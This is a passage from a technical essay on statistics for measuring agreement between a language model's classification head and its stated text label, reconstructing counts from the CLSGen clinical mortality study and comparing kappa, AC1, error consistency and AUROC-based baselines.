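Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π), which AC1 subtracts as chance agreement, is also the rate at which two independent raters with the same class frequencies would disagree. As a class becomes rarer, this rate falls towards zero, so AC1 subtracts less as chance matches become more common. They show that AC1 can be close to 1 for two unrelated raters. It can also be high when agreement is as low as the raters’ class frequencies allow. If two raters each call 90 per cent of cases positive, they must agree on at least 80 per cent, and at that minimum AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11.

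The same thing happens with the discharge notes. In the table below, each set of labels flags 10 of 1,000 notes, and only the number flagged by both varies. The last column shows another proposed alternative, 2*A* − 1, which is known both as Holley and Guilford's G and as "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa".

| Shared flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | AC1 | 2*A* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
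| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

AC1 is 0.98 even when the head and the text never flag the same patient, so it is unsuitable as the main measure for checking whether they identify the same high-risk patients.

In Gwet's example, 1 per cent of people have the trait, and each of the two skilled raters flags 5.9 per cent of people, mostly by mistake. The other rater confirms fewer than one in five of those flags, so a kappa of 0.14 is a fair description of their agreement. But Gwet does show that kappa depends on both the quality of the raters and the frequency of the classes. A kappa from a task in which 4 per cent of patients die therefore can't be compared directly with one from a task with balanced classes.

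Other authors prefer the alternatives. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) recommends AC1 once one class makes up more than 60 per cent of cases, which would cover most medical prediction tasks. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the statistic B, which in our notation is (*a*² + *d*²) / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)]. B is also 0.98 when the two sets of 10 flags do not overlap. Silveira and Siqueira calculated ten statistics for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 cases, and concluded that 2*A* − 1 was best, closely followed by AC1. However, they used 2*A* − 1 as the benchmark for the others after it had performed best on a set of sample tables. Since 2*A* − 1 is only raw agreement on a different scale, any statistic that corrects for class frequencies was bound to score worse.

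Another criticism of kappa, which is harder to answer, is that it can be higher when the two verdicts have different class frequencies, even if raw agreement is the same. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two tables of 100 cases with 60 per cent agreement. In one, both raters say "yes" 60 times, and kappa is 0.17. In the other, one rater says "yes" 60 times and the other only 30 times, and kappa is 0.26. A head that systematically predicts more deaths than the text could thus get a higher kappa than one that predicts the same number, with equal raw agreement. Publishing the four counts avoids the dispute, because readers can see the imbalance and calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

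### Verbal grades

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch proposed the scale to help discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

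When flags are rare, one more shared flag can change the label given to a kappa. Six shared flags out of ten give a kappa of 0.60, or "moderate" agreement, and a seventh raises it to 0.70, or "substantial". Other scales use different words and boundaries. According to Silveira and Siqueira's comparison, a kappa of 0.76 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on Altman's and "excellent" on Fleiss's.

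The grades mean even less when researchers apply them to other statistics. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), two raters' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" agreement on the scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial". Vach and Gerke argue that researchers should not use the scale for AC1, because AC1 tends to be higher than kappa.

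Even for kappa, no fixed scale can determine how much agreement is enough. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, says the level needed depends on how the assessment will be used. If the text is meant to explain the head's warnings to a doctor, the relevant fact is that 4 of the 10 warnings come with a paragraph that predicts survival.

### Agreement is not calibration

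A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. If the head gives a group of patients a 30 per cent risk of death, about 30 per cent of them should die. Calibration compares the head with the gold labels, whereas an agreement check compares it with the text, so a head can do well on one and badly on the other. If the head gives 100 patients a 90 per cent risk, the text says "death" for all of them, and 20 die, agreement is complete but calibration is very poor. A head that gives every patient a 4 per cent risk is well calibrated overall if 4 per cent die, but its probabilities cannot track the text, and AUROC-Alignment would be 0.5.

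A confidence score can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones well. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on 842 questions, including the confidence the model stated in words, converted to a probability, and how far ten sampled answers agreed. The stated confidence had the smaller average calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, but only because it stayed near the overall rate of correct answers, which was 28 per cent. The agreement between sampled answers was twice as good on resolution, which reflects how well a score separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

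A simple plot groups the notes by the head's probability and shows the share of each group for which the text says "death". It looks like a calibration plot, but the vertical axis shows stated labels instead of actual deaths. When the outcome is rare, most notes have very low probabilities, so the groups there should be narrower, and the plot should show how many notes each group contains.

The expected shape depends on how the program picks tokens. Suppose the head's probability is exactly the probability that the model assigns to the "death" label, and that the model writes the label immediately, without an explanation. If the program draws the label at random from the model's own distribution (a temperature of 1), the text says "death" for 30 per cent of the notes at 0.30, and the points lie on the diagonal. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable label, so the curve is a step that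 jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at 0.5. A temperature *T* between 0 and 1 gives a curve in between, because the program divides the label margin by *T* before it converts it to a probability:

| Head's probability | Share "death" at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 99% | 100% |

The diagonal implies considerable disagreement, because the head's label is fixed while the sampled labels vary from one draw to the next. The same model would show perfect agreement with greedy decoding. Two studies of the same model can therefore report quite different kappa values just because they used different decoding settings. When the model writes an explanation first, the temperature also affects every word of the explanation, and no simple formula gives the expected curve.

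The plot can also reveal a misplaced threshold. In the example with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, the curve rises from 0 to 100 per cent between those two values, which is why AUROC-Alignment is perfect while kappa at 0.5 is zero.

A gradual slope means something different under greedy decoding than under sampling. Greedy decoding has little or no randomness, so if 30 per cent of the notes at 0.30 get the label "death", the text must depend on some difference between those notes that the head's probability does not reflect. Under sampling, the random draws alone could produce that 30 per cent. Both explanations put the plotted point at 30 per cent, but ten sampled replies per note can separate them. If the draws are responsible, a typical note at 0.30 will get about three "death" labels out of ten. If the notes differ, some will get ten and most will get none.

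## What have published checks reported?

CLSGen is the main published case because Yoon and colleagues compared its two outputs directly, using two agreement statistics on each of three tasks. Other researchers who build two-headed models mostly report how accurate the outputs are, but not how often they match.

### What CLSGen reported

Yoon and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained its LoRA matrices and a classification head together for up to 20 passes through the data.

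Two of the tasks use the same discharge notes, 34,759 for training and 7,568 for testing. One is to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days, and the other is to predict whether the patient will die within 90 days. The third task, CliniFact, is to judge whether the abstract of a published article supports a claim from a clinical trial. It has only 1,260 training items and 394 test items.

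Keeping only explanations whose verdict matched the gold label removed many of the patients who died. In the 30-day development data, the model that wrote the explanations produced no usable explanation with the right verdict for 138 of the 302 patients who died, but only 101 of the 7,203 who survived. Yoon and colleagues point out that some of these deaths may be impossible to predict, such as that of a stable patient who dies in a car crash on the way home. If the filter had a similar effect on the training notes, the deaths used to train both outputs were mainly those that the notes made plausible.

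The table below lists the agreement results on the test data. Its last column comes from a separate check of the explanation against the stated label.

| Task | AUROC-Alignment | Kappa, threshold 0.5 | Kappa, tuned threshold | Explanation–label kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.984 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.987 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.960 | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.975 |
| CliniFact | 0.989 | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.891 |

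Yoon and colleagues infer from the first column that fine-tuning lets the two heads "share a unified internal representation". They say the scores suggest this, but they did not test it separately. They describe the kappa values as moderate to substantial agreement and refer the reader to the limitations of measures that need a threshold.

To check the explanations, Yoon and colleagues gave a second language model only the explanation and asked which class it implied. The answer differed from the stated label in 0.03 per cent of readable replies at 30 days, 0.18 per cent at 90 days and 4.8 per cent on CliniFact. The check is easy to pass if the explanation states its conclusion, because the second model only has to repeat it. The check also compares two parts of the same text, so an explanation can match the stated label while both contradict the classification head. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless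 call the result strong evidence that the explanation is closely aligned with "the actual classification result".

CLSGen also reports on a version trained on the classification error alone. Kappa between the head and the text fell from the start of training, well before the text became unreadable. After the 11th pass the model almost never produced a reply in the required format, and by the 13th it was writing strings of meaningless syllables. The head and the text shared one network throughout, so a shared network isn't enough to make them agree, and in CLSGen the agreement also depends on training the text.

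### What a kappa of 0.607 means in patients

Yoon and colleagues do not publish the counts behind their kappa values, but readers can reconstruct the counts for the 30-day task from the paper's other figures.

At a threshold of 0.5, the head's recall (the share of actual deaths that it flagged) was 0.1418, and its precision (the share of its flags that were actual deaths) was 0.5606. If between 2 and 6 per cent of the test patients died, the only whole numbers that fit both figures are 261 deaths and 66 flagged notes, of which 37 were flagged correctly.

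The model produced a readable label for 7,561 of the test notes (99.91 per cent). If kappa was calculated on exactly these notes, and they include all 66 of the head's flags, then kappa equals 0.6074 only if the text predicts death for 78 patients and the head flags 44 of them.

| Reconstructed counts | Text: death | Text: alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: death | 44 | 22 | 66 |
| Head: alive | 34 | 7,461 | 7,495 |
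| Total | 78 | 7,483 | 7,561 |

Two other published figures support this table. In the explanation check, the mismatch rate of 0.03 per cent amounts to two replies, and two mismatches give a kappa of 0.9872 only if the text predicted death 78, 79 or 80 times. At the tuned threshold, the head's precision and recall imply 73 flags, and an overlap of 47 with the text's 78 death predictions gives the published kappa of 0.6187. This second calculation assumes that the same threshold was best for kappa and for the score used to tune precision and recall.

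The table is still a reconstruction. If one or two of the notes the head flagged are among the seven without a readable label, the number flagged in the text rises to 79 or 80, but the overlap stays at 44. A cruder estimate, which assumes that the text flags as many notes as the head, gives an overlap of about 40 of 66.

On these counts, raw agreement between the head and the text is 99.3 per cent. But the text predicts survival for 22 of the head's 66 warnings (one in three), and the explanation check implies that nearly all of those 22 texts also give reasons for survival. Of the text's 78 predictions of death, 34 come with a head probability of death below 0.5.

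The AUROC-Alignment of 0.984 looks less impressive given the same counts. On average, a note that the model labels "death" in its text ranks below about 119 notes that it labels "alive", more than the total number it labels "death".

Yoon and colleagues' results on the mortality tasks give little support to their suggestion that a badly placed threshold could explain the gap between the two statistics. Tuning the threshold on development data raised kappa by only 0.011 at 30 days and slightly lowered it at 90 days. At 30 days, the tuned head flagged nearly as many patients as the text did (73 against 78), so most of the remaining disagreement is about which patients to flag.

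The same method gives a single solution for CliniFact, where every reply had a readable label. The head marked 108 of the 394 claims as supported and the text marked 121, with 104 in common. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, only the text marked the claim as supported.

For the 90-day task, the published figures imply that there were 596 deaths and that the head flagged 229 cases, 133 of them correctly. The text probably flagged about 270 cases, roughly 155 of which the head also flagged, but these counts are less certain because 180 replies had no readable label. In all three tasks, then, the text gives the positive label more often than the head does at a threshold of 0.5, which the kappa values do not show.

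The 180 unreadable replies also matter because they are nearly as numerous as the disagreements among the readable replies, roughly 190 according to the reconstruction. Yoon and colleagues do not state how they handled the unreadable replies when calculating kappa.

### What the CLSGen tables leave out

The most surprising omission is the accuracy of CLSGen's stated labels. Yoon and colleagues report precision and recall for the labels that the untrained model states, but for CLSGen they report them only for the head. The reconstructed counts imply that between 15 and 37 of the 44 notes flagged by both the head and the text correspond to actual deaths, as do anywhere from none to all of the 34 flagged only by the text. The text's precision could therefore be anywhere from 19 to 91 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the head, so the counts don't show which of the two a doctor should follow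 when they conflict.

The agreement figures also have no confidence intervals. The study gives standard deviations over repeated runs for several baselines, but not for CLSGen. A rough calculation from the reconstructed counts puts the 95 per cent interval for kappa at about 0.51 to 0.70 on the 30-day task and about 0.82 to 0.92 on CliniFact. The change from 0.607 to 0.619 after tuning is therefore well within sampling error. These intervals reflect only the choice of test cases. Retraining the model with a different random seed could move kappa further, by an amount that can't be estimated from a single trained model.

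The choice of that model adds to the difficulty, because the selection score partly rewarded agreement. The fifth of 20 passes was selected for both mortality tasks, so the test figures do not show how much agreement this kind of fine-tuning usually produces. Agreement scores for the other passes would have been useful evidence, because the inference to a unified representation is about what fine-tuning does in general.

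There is also probably an error in the data tables. They list 302 deaths among the development patients at both 30 and 90 days, with identical totals. The test results imply more than twice as many deaths at 90 days as at 30, so the 90-day row most likely repeats the 30-day counts. This does not affect the agreement scores, but it makes it impossible to judge the effect of the explanation filter at 90 days.

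Some studies in other fields publish much more of the data a reader needs to check agreement. *From Geometric Labels to Semantic Understanding of Indoor Building Components* (2026) compares two groups of reviewers who judged whether 800 generated texts needed correction. Both groups said no for 748 texts and yes for 41. They disagreed on the other 11, with one group alone saying yes for 5 and the other alone for 6. A reader can use these four counts to confirm the reported kappa of 0.874, see that the groups were about equally strict, and calculate a confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.95.

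*Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) compares a model's reading of child welfare records with human review. It reports both kappa and a version of kappa adjusted for class frequencies, along with 95 per cent intervals for precision. It also compares two separate runs on about 15,000 records to measure the model's agreement with itself. A repeated run like this would be useful in any comparison of a classification head with generated text.

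### Other models with a head and a text output

Several content moderation models have a similar design. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to classify captioned images both by writing "benign" or "hateful" and, separately, through a logistic regression classifier. They first trained it to minimise the sum of the two errors, as in CLSGen. They then froze the language model and trained only the added classifier and the small network that feeds it.

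They scored the two outputs separately on the same test sets, but did not report how often the outputs matched on individual memes. Accuracy can only place limits on that. Two verdicts with two possible classes agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*, agreement must lie between |*p* + *q* − 1|, where their errors overlap as little as possible, and 1 − |*p* − *q*|, where they overlap as much as possible. For the version built on Qwen2VL-7B, this gives:

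| Training data → test data | Text accuracy | Head accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatefulMemes → HatefulMemes | 81.9% | 82.1% | 64.0–99.8% |
| HarMeme → HarMeme | 88.0% | 88.1% | 76.1–99.9% |
| HarMeme → HatefulMemes | 64.3% | 55.4% | 19.7–91.1% |
| HatefulMemes → HarMeme | 60.3% | 52.2% | 12.5–91.9% |

The accuracies in the first row are almost equal, but the two outputs could still disagree on more than a third of the memes. When the test memes came from a different dataset, the accuracies differed more, so the outputs must have disagreed on at least 8 or 9 per cent of cases. The threshold is not the only reason for this gap, because the text output also gave a better ranking of the memes, with an AUROC of 0.70 on HatefulMemes against 0.60 for the head.

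This result bears directly on the CLSGen claim because this model computes both outputs from the same final hidden state, yet they diverged on unfamiliar data. The second training stage may have widened the gap, since it changed the computation leading to the head's output but not the one leading to the text. Either way, two outputs can depend on the same hidden state in different ways, so a test on familiar data may overstate their agreement elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues tested CLSGen only on data from the same sources as its training data.

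In *KID*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a text head and a classification head on a summed error to detect harmful memes. Their model receives the meme and a description of its cultural references written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It produces a sentence such as "This meme is harmful" and a set of class probabilities, and the classification head makes the final decision. These outputs are enough to check agreement, but Li and colleagues report only AUROC, accuracy and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall). Adding the classification head to text-only training raised the average F1 across classes by 2.6 to 5.0 points on three datasets. This result compares two differently trained models, so it doesn't measure whether the two heads of one model agree.

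The paper nevertheless claims that joint training "forces the model to align its internal representation" with both concepts and decision boundaries. It also claims that, for a meme about Corona beer, the text head stated a correction that enabled the classification head to choose the right target. This second claim is doubtful because, in the paper's own design, the classification head reads the last token of the input and never receives the sentence that the text head writes. The text head could have helped during training, but one correctly classified meme cannot show that it did.

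Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, trained another two-headed model to write explanations but switched off its text output at test time, so there is no stated label to compare with its classification probabilities. Switching off the text made classification 96 to 142 times faster than writing out the reasoning first. They reported accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks, where the method improved the average score by 0.65 to 5.47 per cent in relative terms.

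One of their experiments bears on whether the two routes interact. For Llama-3.1-8B, they attached explanations from the wrong examples to the training texts, and the head's average score fell from 87.5 to 82.5. When the answers in those texts were also wrong, it fell to 45.1. If the labels used to train the head stayed correct, errors in the text must have damaged the head through the weights the two routes share. Each figure comes from a single run, but changing one route and measuring the other reveals more about their connection than an agreement score from an unaltered model does.

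Other studies train two separate models, one that generates labels and one with a classification head, and compare them. *MAD-Guard* (2026) does this for detecting AI-generated images, starting both models from Qwen3-VL-8B and training them on the same 2,400 examples. It reports 94.9 per cent accuracy for the model that writes "REAL" or "FAKE" and 93.1 per cent for the one with a head. It attributes the difference to pretraining, which has already given the two words a meaning, whereas the head starts from random weights. Training the head on additional tasks raised its accuracy to 96.4 per cent.

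*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) similarly compares three settings for screening harmful requests: a model that writes its reasoning and then a verdict, a model that writes only the verdict, and a classification head. Such comparisons help a builder choose which output to use, but they don't show whether the two outputs of a single model match. They could supply a useful baseline if the researchers published the verdicts case by case.

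### Figures that resemble head–text agreement

Reports on explainable moderation often give a score for "consistency", but the term usually refers to something other than agreement between a model's classification probabilities and its stated labels. *BLM-Guard* (2026), which describes a system for screening advertisements, uses a judge based on GPT-4o to score how well the model's reasoning follows the moderation principles, from 0 to 1, and interprets higher scores as more consistent reasoning. The judge compares the reasoning with a set of rules, so a text could score highly and still contradict a classification head.

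*SafeVision* (2025) describes an image moderator that can either return a quick classification or write an explanation. The evaluation compares the quick mode with eight classifiers and the explanatory mode with four vision-language models, but doesn't compare the two modes with each other on the same images. It measures accuracy, speed and explanation quality, with a judge model scoring the explanations out of 10 for precision, conciseness and consistency with the image.

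The check in *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxic language, is closer to the explanation check in CLSGen. It uses a model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another, and applies it to the explanation, the predicted label and the label's definition. *SMARTER* suggests that moderators could run this check routinely and receive an alert when inconsistency passes a set level. A similar alert would work for a two-headed model whenever the classification head and the stated label differ, but a check confined to the text would miss these differences.

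The question also arises in radiology, where hospitals may want both a probability for each finding and a written report. *Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance* (2026) gives an overall agreement of 0.957, on a set of chest scans, between two methods of extracting 18 findings from written reports. One method uses a large language model, and the other uses a smaller classifier trained on 800 annotated reports. The result is useful evidence about the extraction step, but it does not show how well an image classifier's probabilities agree with the text of a report.

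Another approach is to make the text depend on the classifier. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system in which a classifier produces labels and probabilities, and a separate component turns them into a report without seeing the image. The report's findings should match the classifier's because the second component has no other source for them. High agreement would therefore confirm that this component copies its input correctly, but would not be evidence of a shared internal representation. The text can still include details that the classifier did not supply, and one report shown in the paper gives a ratio of heart width to chest width that the system had never measured.

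*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) uses disagreement between a classifier's scores and a written report to find possible errors. A fixed image classifier scores nine findings, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters compares those scores with an existing report. If the classifier gives a high score for fluid around the lungs and the report doesn't mention it, the model should flag an omission. The training set contains 1,816 labelled pairs of reports and scores. Because the output names the finding and the type of conflict for each report, which an average agreement score does not, a radiologist can go back to the image and decide whether the classifier or the report is wrong.

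## How much agreement would appear without a shared representation?

Two classifiers can agree most of the time just because both are usually right. Gwet's two raters, each right 95 per cent of the time with unrelated mistakes, agreed in 90.5 per cent of cases. In general, unrelated classifiers with accuracies *p* and *q* are both right in a share *pq* of cases and both wrong in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With only two classes they agree either way, so their expected agreement is

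*C* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the classification head and the text are both 99 per cent accurate, *C* is 98 per cent. They could come from two separate models and still agree this often, so only agreement above *C* can be evidence of a shared representation.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score for this excess, called error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people:

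error consistency = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of cases in which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. In a two-class task, this equals raw agreement. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the two accuracies instead of from how often each classifier chooses each class.

Suppose two classifiers each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If the mistakes are unrelated, both classifiers will get two or three of the same cases wrong. If they get 25 of the same cases wrong, raw agreement is 95 per cent and error consistency is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47.

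Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies". Two systems that work in the same way should find the same inputs difficult, so a score of zero counts against a common strategy, though a high score doesn't establish one. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always return the same result.

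In their own results, the highest error consistency among 16 separately trained image classifiers was 0.793, between a network with 121 layers and one with 18. Part of this agreement may come from how they converted the networks' outputs into answers. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) reanalysed similar data and found that the rule for converting 1,000 fine-grained categories into 16 broad ones made the networks favour the same few answers. Such a shared preference raises error consistency even if the networks respond to different features of the image.

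Error consistency is also hard to interpret when the accuracies differ. Take one classifier that makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases and another that makes 100, including the same 10. The overlap is as large as it can be, and ten times what chance would produce, but error consistency is only 0.17. If exactly one of the classifiers is perfect, the score is always 0, as Klein and colleagues prove. Qian and colleagues derive a ceiling from the accuracy gap *d* alone:

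error consistency ≤ (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²)

Two classifiers can reach this ceiling only if one's accuracy is as far above 50 per cent as the other's is below it, so the ceiling is far too high for a pair of accurate classifiers. For accuracies of 99 and 90 per cent, the ceiling is 0.82, but the true maximum is 0.17.

Tasks with more than two classes add another difficulty, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version called CAPA that counts them as disagreement and also uses the models' probabilities. For a head and a stated label, CAPA's observed agreement would be the average probability that the head gives to the class named in the text. If the head gives a note a 0.31 probability of death and the stated label is "alive", the note would contribute 0.69. This avoids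 the threshold, but CAPA still calculates its chance level from overall accuracy.

### Why overall accuracy is a poor baseline for rare deaths

The formula for *C* assumes that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every case. In the 30-day task, CLSGen's head missed 224 of 261 deaths but wrongly flagged only 29 of 7,307 survivors, according to counts reconstructed from the published figures. A hypothetical second classifier that missed the same share of deaths and flagged the same share of survivors, but picked the patients at random within each group, would miss many of the same deaths because each classifier misses most deaths. The error consistency between the two would be 0.75, and it would be 1 for two classifiers that never predict death.

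The reconstructed counts give an error consistency between 0.87 and 0.90 for CLSGen's actual head and text, which is less impressive when compared with a baseline of 0.75.

It is better to calculate the baseline separately for each gold label. If the head and the text are unrelated among the patients who died, and also among those who survived, the expected number of shared flags is

(head's correct flags × text's correct flags) / deaths + (head's false flags × text's false flags) / survivors

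The head flagged 37 patients correctly and 29 incorrectly. The text flagged about 78 patients, of whom at most 71 can have died. The formula then gives no more than about 10 shared flags and a kappa of at most 0.13. The reconstructed overlap is 44 flags and the published kappa is 0.61, so accuracy alone would produce far less agreement than this.

For CliniFact, by contrast, the same calculation predicts between 78 and 95 shared positive labels, compared with a reconstructed 104, and a kappa between 0.55 and 0.76, compared with the published 0.87. Most of the agreement on this task is expected because both outputs are usually right. CliniFact has the highest kappa of the three tasks, but much of it is not evidence of a shared representation.

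### A baseline for AUROC-Alignment

The same assumption gives a baseline for AUROC-Alignment. Let *G* be the head's ordinary AUROC, measured against the gold labels. Let *a* be the share of the text's "death" labels that are correct, and *b* the share of its "alive" labels that are correct (these are proportions, unlike the counts *a* and *b* in the earlier tables). Now pick one note that the text labels "death" and one that it labels "alive". There are four possibilities:

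| Patient labelled "death" | Patient labelled "alive" | Probability | Chance that the head ranks the "death" note higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | Survived | *ab* | *G* |
| Died | Died | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
| Survived | Survived | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| Survived | Died | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 1 − *G* |

When both patients had the same outcome, the head has no reason to favour the one that the text labels "death", because we have assumed that nothing connects the outputs except the truth. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

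baseline = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1)(*G* − 0.5)

For a head with an AUROC of 0.99 and text labels that are correct 98 per cent of the time in each class, the baseline is 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.49 = 0.97. Two accurate but unrelated outputs would therefore produce an AUROC-Alignment of 0.97, so that score alone is not evidence that the outputs are closely connected.

Since *a* + *b* − 1 can't exceed 1, the baseline can't exceed *G* as long as *G* is above 0.5. This gives a quick test that doesn't need the accuracy of the text. If AUROC-Alignment is higher than the head's own AUROC, the outputs must have something in common besides the truth, apart from sampling error. CLSGen passes on all three tasks:

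| Task | Head's AUROC (*G*) | Baseline | AUROC-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.859 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.984 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.857 | at most 0.857 | 0.960 |
| CliniFact | 0.946 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.989 |

The values are ranges because the reconstructed counts leave the accuracy of the text uncertain. On CliniFact, the gap between the last column and *G* is only 0.043, two to three times its standard error by a rough calculation. On the mortality tasks, the gap is too large for sampling error to explain, and the head predicts the label stated in the text much better than it predicts actual deaths.

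The quick test is inconclusive when AUROC-Alignment is below *G*, because the baseline may be even lower. An investigator then needs *a* and *b*, which is another reason to publish the accuracy of the stated labels.

### What else the two outputs could share

The calculation shows that the truth can't be the only link between CLSGen's outputs, but several other explanations remain. The simplest is that both outputs respond to the same cues in the note, such as metastatic cancer. Two separate models that follow the same cues can agree with each other more than with the gold labels, as CLSGen's outputs do, because both may predict death for a patient who looks likely to die but survives.

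Separate language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would raise these rates even if the models had no connection. Similarly, a classification head and the model's text can agree without a shared representation because both respond to the same cues.

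More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company made each model. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a link between them. This measure is uninformative for the mortality tasks, where two wrong labels always match.

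Comparisons of probes show the same pattern inside the models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and also fitted probes to each model's hidden states. They then counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, this share is

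*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)] √[*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

Unrelated errors would produce an overlap of *e*₁*e*₂, and the rest comes from correlation. For one type of probe, two models both accepted 9.1 per cent of the false claims. The error rates alone accounted for 5.4 points of this overlap, and correlation accounted for the other 3.7. The average correlation was 0.28 for these probes and 0.25 for the models' text answers. No two of these models shared a hidden state, so errors are normally positively correlated even between separate networks.

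Shared training labels could also produce agreement. CLSGen's head and text are trained on the same gold labels and the same filtered selection of notes, so both could learn to miss the same kind of patient. Gorbett and colleagues tested a milder version of this effect by refitting the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the training examples. The error correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic regression probes and did not fall for the other type, so shared examples explained only a small part of the correlation in that study. However, those probes were fitted to finished models, whereas training on CLSGen's labels also changes the model itself.

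The two outputs also share the small trained matrices, or adapters, that CLSGen adds to the original model. This is closer to what Yoon and colleagues mean by a unified representation, but it is a weaker claim, because the adapters change the model's calculations at every token, and the head and the text could use different results of those calculations. Finally, the choice of training pass favoured versions whose outputs agreed on the development notes. This effect is probably small compared with the 0.125 gap between AUROC-Alignment and *G* at 30 days, but nobody can estimate it without the scores for the other passes.

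### Outputs trained separately and together

If sharing trained weights were enough to align two outputs, joint training should bring them closer than separate training does. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik, Alves and Kordik, 2025) makes this comparison for two text outputs. One is a short answer that names a class. The other is an explanation that works through the decision step by step and ends by naming a class. Alignment is the share of cases in which the two classes match.

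They trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers in three tasks. One task was to apply a logistic regression to eight numbers, another to follow a decision tree seven levels deep, and the last to decide real mortgage applications by the rules of a fictional review process, a decision tree expressed in sentences. Each task had 2,000 training inputs and 200 test inputs. They trained the models in three ways:

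- **Separate:** one copy of the model learns to write answers and another learns to write explanations.
- **Joint:** a single model learns both, and writes one or the other depending on a command. Neither output is visible when the model writes the other.
- **Joint with reasoning:** the model first writes a compact sequence of intermediate decisions. It then writes the answer and the explanation independently, with that sequence in its input both times.

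The results for one of the models, Mistral 7B, show the pattern. The last column is the agreement *C* expected from the two accuracies if the errors were unrelated.

| Task | Training | Answer accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Alignment | Expected (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Separate | 83.0% | 99.5% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| | Joint | 55.5% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| | Joint with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
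| Decision tree | Separate | 53.0% | 98.5% | 51.5% | 52.9% |
| | Joint | 50.0% | 99.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| | Joint with reasoning | 84.5% | 84.0% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| Mortgages | Separate | 85.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 81.5% |
| | Joint | 81.0% | 98.0% | 82.0% | 79.8% |
| | Joint with reasoning | 98.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 97.0% |

Joint training did not improve alignment. Averaged over the five models, alignment on the decision tree was 54 per cent with separate training and 48 per cent with joint training, both close to chance. On the mortgages it was 85 and 84 per cent respectively. A model could evidently write a correct explanation yet fail to give the same class in a one-word answer, even though the same weights produced both.

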